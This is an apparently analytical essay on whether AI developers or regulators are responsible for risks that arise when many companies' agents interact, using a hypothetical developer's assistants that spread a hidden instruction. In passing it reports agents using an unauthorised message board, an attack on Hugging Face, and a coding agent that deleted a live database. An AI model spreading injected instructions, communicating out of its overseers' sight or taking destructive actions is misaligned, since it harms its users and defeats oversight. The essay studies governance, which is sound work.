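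Structural risks are harms that arise when several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and that changing just one person's behaviour, or one AI's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. Shah and colleagues leave them out because each one often needs its own solution, and that solution may be a new norm or institution, which a developer would struggle to create. They still expect some of their technical work to help. For example, if developers learn to train models to follow any rule they are given, governments will be able to regulate models with rules that are hard to state precisely.

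Their reason concerns who can solve a structural problem, but a developer may be able to detect a problem that it can't solve. It is also hard to tell whether a risk is structural without studying the whole group. In the earlier example, the rival supplied 70% of the assistants. Each of them passed a hidden instruction to an average of 1.5 others, compared with 0.4 for each of Tarn's, and the instruction kept spreading. Even if Tarn's assistants stopped passing it on, the overall average would be 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, so Tarn might conclude that the problem was structural and leave it to a regulator. But if the rival reduced its figure to 1.2 while Tarn's stayed at 0.4, the overall average would be 0.96 and the instruction would die out. One company's safety controls could therefore prevent the harm, but nobody would know this without figures from both companies.

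Reid and colleagues divide responsibility according to where agents interact. In their first tier, one organisation governs every agent and can act alone. In the second, several organisations accept common rules, as they might in an online marketplace. The marketplace's operator can then delay transactions, or pause trading if too many agents suddenly do the same thing. The organisations can also agree to test their agents together and to tell one another about failures. None of this requires a regulator, and a developer that runs such a marketplace would have the operator's powers itself.

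The third tier is the open internet, where agents meet strangers and no one is in charge. Here Reid and colleagues find several necessary jobs that nobody is doing:

| What is missing | What already exists | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A way to identify the person or company behind an agent | Technical standards for digital identities | No widely trusted body issues identities to agents |
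| Reputation scores that fake identities can't inflate | Ordinary ratings systems | Platforms would have to agree on a common system |
| A way to stop a failure that spreads across platforms | Circuit breakers in financial markets and emergency teams in cybersecurity | Nobody has brought the operators together, and the law may not protect an operator that orders a halt |
| A way to notice when a group of agents gains dangerous combined abilities | Early research on monitoring | No one can see enough of the agents |

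The first gap is already large. Security researchers studied Moltbook, a social network for more than 1.5 million AI agents, and found only about 17,000 people behind them. Websites once had a similar problem, which Let's Encrypt largely solved by issuing free certificates automatically. Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards body might do the same for agents, but none has taken on the job.

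This finding supports part of the division-of-labour premise, because no single developer could fill these gaps. But Reid and colleagues find that governments have not filled them either, and they make no recommendations for governments. Some of the gaps may also need a public service more than a regulator. A law requiring every agent to have a verified identity would achieve little if nobody issued the identities.

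Experts seem to consider both developers and governments responsible for addressing AI risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. Participants rated how responsible seven kinds of organisation or person were for addressing each of 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating was 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, both for developers of general-purpose AI and for governments, regulators and standards bodies, which were rated as one group.

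One of the 24 risks, competitive dynamics, clearly depends on many developers, because it concerns companies or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems. On average, experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. With practical and affordable precautions, the estimate fell to about 7%. These figures are opinions about unprecedented events, but they suggest that experts think much of the danger from competition is avoidable.

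The ratings don't show who should do which job, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of the duty to act, the ability to act and the extent to which an organisation contributes to the harm. A developer might score highly because it causes a risk, and a government because it has the power to stop it. Still, the high ratings for both groups count against the view that a government's responsibility for a risk relieves developers of theirs.

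### Whether anyone has accepted the task

Tarn could rely on regulators as Komatsu relied on Sharp only if some public body were responsible for what happens when many companies' agents interact.

Existing laws cover some risks beyond the model itself, but they still start from the model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using those models. It links these risks to the models' capabilities and includes harm that could spread through the businesses that build on a model. Tarn would therefore have to consider how a flaw in Tarn-4 might affect a thousand hospitals. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. Its definition of catastrophic risk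 covers harm to which a developer's model materially contributes. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. Neither law expressly requires a developer to test its agents alongside a rival's.

In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the accord but warned that a single company could endanger the public by breaking its commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

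Amodei made this warning in an essay of 30 November that called for federal legislation. He proposed five rules:

- Companies would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees.
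- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors.
- The government could stop a company from training or using a model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards.

States could pass stricter laws, and companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a waiting period itself, but of only 14 days. The difference shows why a company might prefer a law to a promise, since a long wait hurts Anthropic less if its American rivals have to wait too.

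All five rules concern what a company does with its own models. If Congress passed them, each model would face stronger checks, but nobody would necessarily study what the hospital's and the insurer's agents do to each other. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban AI too powerful for people to control. The bill is much stricter than Amodei's proposal, but it too would judge each AI by its own abilities.

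Amodei's testing rule could still help fill the gap. An agency that tested every leading developer's models could connect them in one simulated hospital, without asking the companies to show their models to one another. Congress would only have to make sure the agency had the authority and staff to run such tests.

It is uncertain whether any of this will become law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and could pass a bill, though the White House may resist it. OpenAI's call for shared limits on AI does not fill the gap either. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the call doesn't name anyone to check that companies comply.

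Speed may be an even harder problem. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) observes that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI can change beyond recognition in that time. He writes that Anthropic and other safety advocates had mostly sought modest measures such as transparency laws because nothing more seemed possible, though these measures were "not enough". Developers who leave ecosystem risk to regulators are therefore relying on institutions that Amodei, who heads a leading developer, considers far too slow.

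A defender can reply that this is a criticism of governments, because a shopkeeper in a town with no fire brigade does not become responsible for every fire there. That is true, but the shopkeeper should still warn the neighbours about smoke from the shop, and should be especially careful when no brigade will come.

### What only a developer can supply

Even a fast and powerful regulator would depend on developers for much of its information. It could not ask Tarn for records of an incident it had never heard about.

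OpenAI staff found agents using an unauthorised message board in May 2026, several weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company had yet been hurt, so a law requiring reports only of serious harm would not have covered the discovery. A regulator that received reports of near misses like this one from several developers might notice that agents at different companies had begun to contact one another in similar ways, while each company might see only a minor fault in its own systems.

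Developers rarely share this kind of information. Reid and colleagues find that public databases mostly record failures that were already public, such as a coding agent that deleted a company's live database. Companies also discover many subtler failures internally, but fear that reporting them would damage their reputations. Regulators are therefore least likely to hear about the failures they could learn the most from.

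A regulator also needs to know how people are using AI. Tarn can count how many hospitals use its assistant, how many other companies' agents the assistant talks to, and how often those agents send it suspicious instructions. A survey of hospitals would be less informative, since many would not know which model their suppliers' agents run on.

Finally, Tarn knows its own plans. If it tells a regulator that it intends to let its assistants accept instructions from suppliers' agents next month, the regulator could use that time to test the change with the main suppliers. Without a warning, the regulator would start work after thousands of agents were connected. Weidinger and colleagues describe a general difficulty with new technology, which is that early evaluation has the most influence over a product but the least information about its effects, while later evaluation has the opposite problem.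 A developer's warning gives the regulator better information while the product is still easy to change.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one member discovers a way around its model's safeguards, the others can check whether the same trick works on theirs. The agreement is evidence that competitors can share some safety information without a law requiring it. But it is voluntary and covers only member companies, so it does not by itself give regulators or hospitals access to what the members have learned.

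To make these contributions, Tarn has to do more than assess Tarn-4. It can't report how often its assistants pass on a malicious instruction unless it has tested several of them together or studied their messages in real use. If its safety framework covers only the model, Tarn may not have anyone whose job is to find out. A developer can reasonably leave the decision about an industry-wide rule to a regulator, but it still has to do some of the assessment that a good decision would depend on.

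The duty can have clear limits. Tarn would describe its own agents and what they encounter, without estimating the risk of the whole healthcare system or judging its rivals. The regulator would combine the reports, much as financial regulators combine the results of banks' stress tests. If there is no regulator to receive a report, Tarn can still warn the hospitals and suppliers whose agents are at risk.

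### Cost, secrecy and privacy

Reporting takes time that a company could spend on repairs, and a fixed set of forms would burden a start-up more than it would OpenAI. Regulators could reduce this burden by asking for a few figures that developers already collect, and by exempting companies that run few agents. Tests with other companies' agents would be more expensive, so a regulator might require them only for agents used in settings such as hospitals and power grids, where a failure could kill people.

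A more serious objection is that a report could reveal confidential information, such as a developer's customers, its unreleased products or a weakness that nobody has fixed. Publishing an unfixed weakness would help attackers. A developer that looked hard for failures and reported them honestly might also appear more dangerous than one that never looked.

Aviation has partly solved this problem. In the United States, pilots and other staff can report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator also waives some penalties for people who promptly report unintentional violations. AI developers could send similar reports to an independent body, which would warn other companies about a flaw without naming the company that found it. Anonymity would be harder, though, because there are few leading developers and an expert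 might recognise one from the details of its system.

Reports to a public body should also raise fewer problems under competition law than agreements among rivals. If Tarn tells a regulator that its agents failed, it has not agreed with anyone to raise prices or delay a product. The regulator would still need to be careful about what it shared, since details of rivals' sales and plans could help companies coordinate their prices.

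Privacy limits what Tarn can share even with a trustworthy regulator. Messages between a hospital and an insurer contain diagnoses, and removing patients' names may not be enough to protect their privacy. Reid and colleagues describe how agents reveal private information even when instructed to withhold it. An agent that turns down an appointment might explain why, or someone might work out the reason from its pattern of refusals. A filter that checks one message at a time can miss what a long exchange reveals.

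Tarn could often send counts instead of messages. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Swift, the network banks use to send payment instructions, in which 13 banks got better at detecting fraud by sharing patterns without sharing customers' data. Similarly, Tarn could report that 40 hospitals had received the same hidden instruction, and describe the instruction without sharing any patient's record.

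Counts cover only what someone decided in advance to measure. Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face because they had the agents' full transcripts. They could have learned little about who was directing whom from a weekly total of messages. Tarn could therefore report counts routinely and keep the full records securely for a limited time. After a serious failure, investigators with legal authority could examine the relevant messages under the same confidentiality rules that apply to other medical records.
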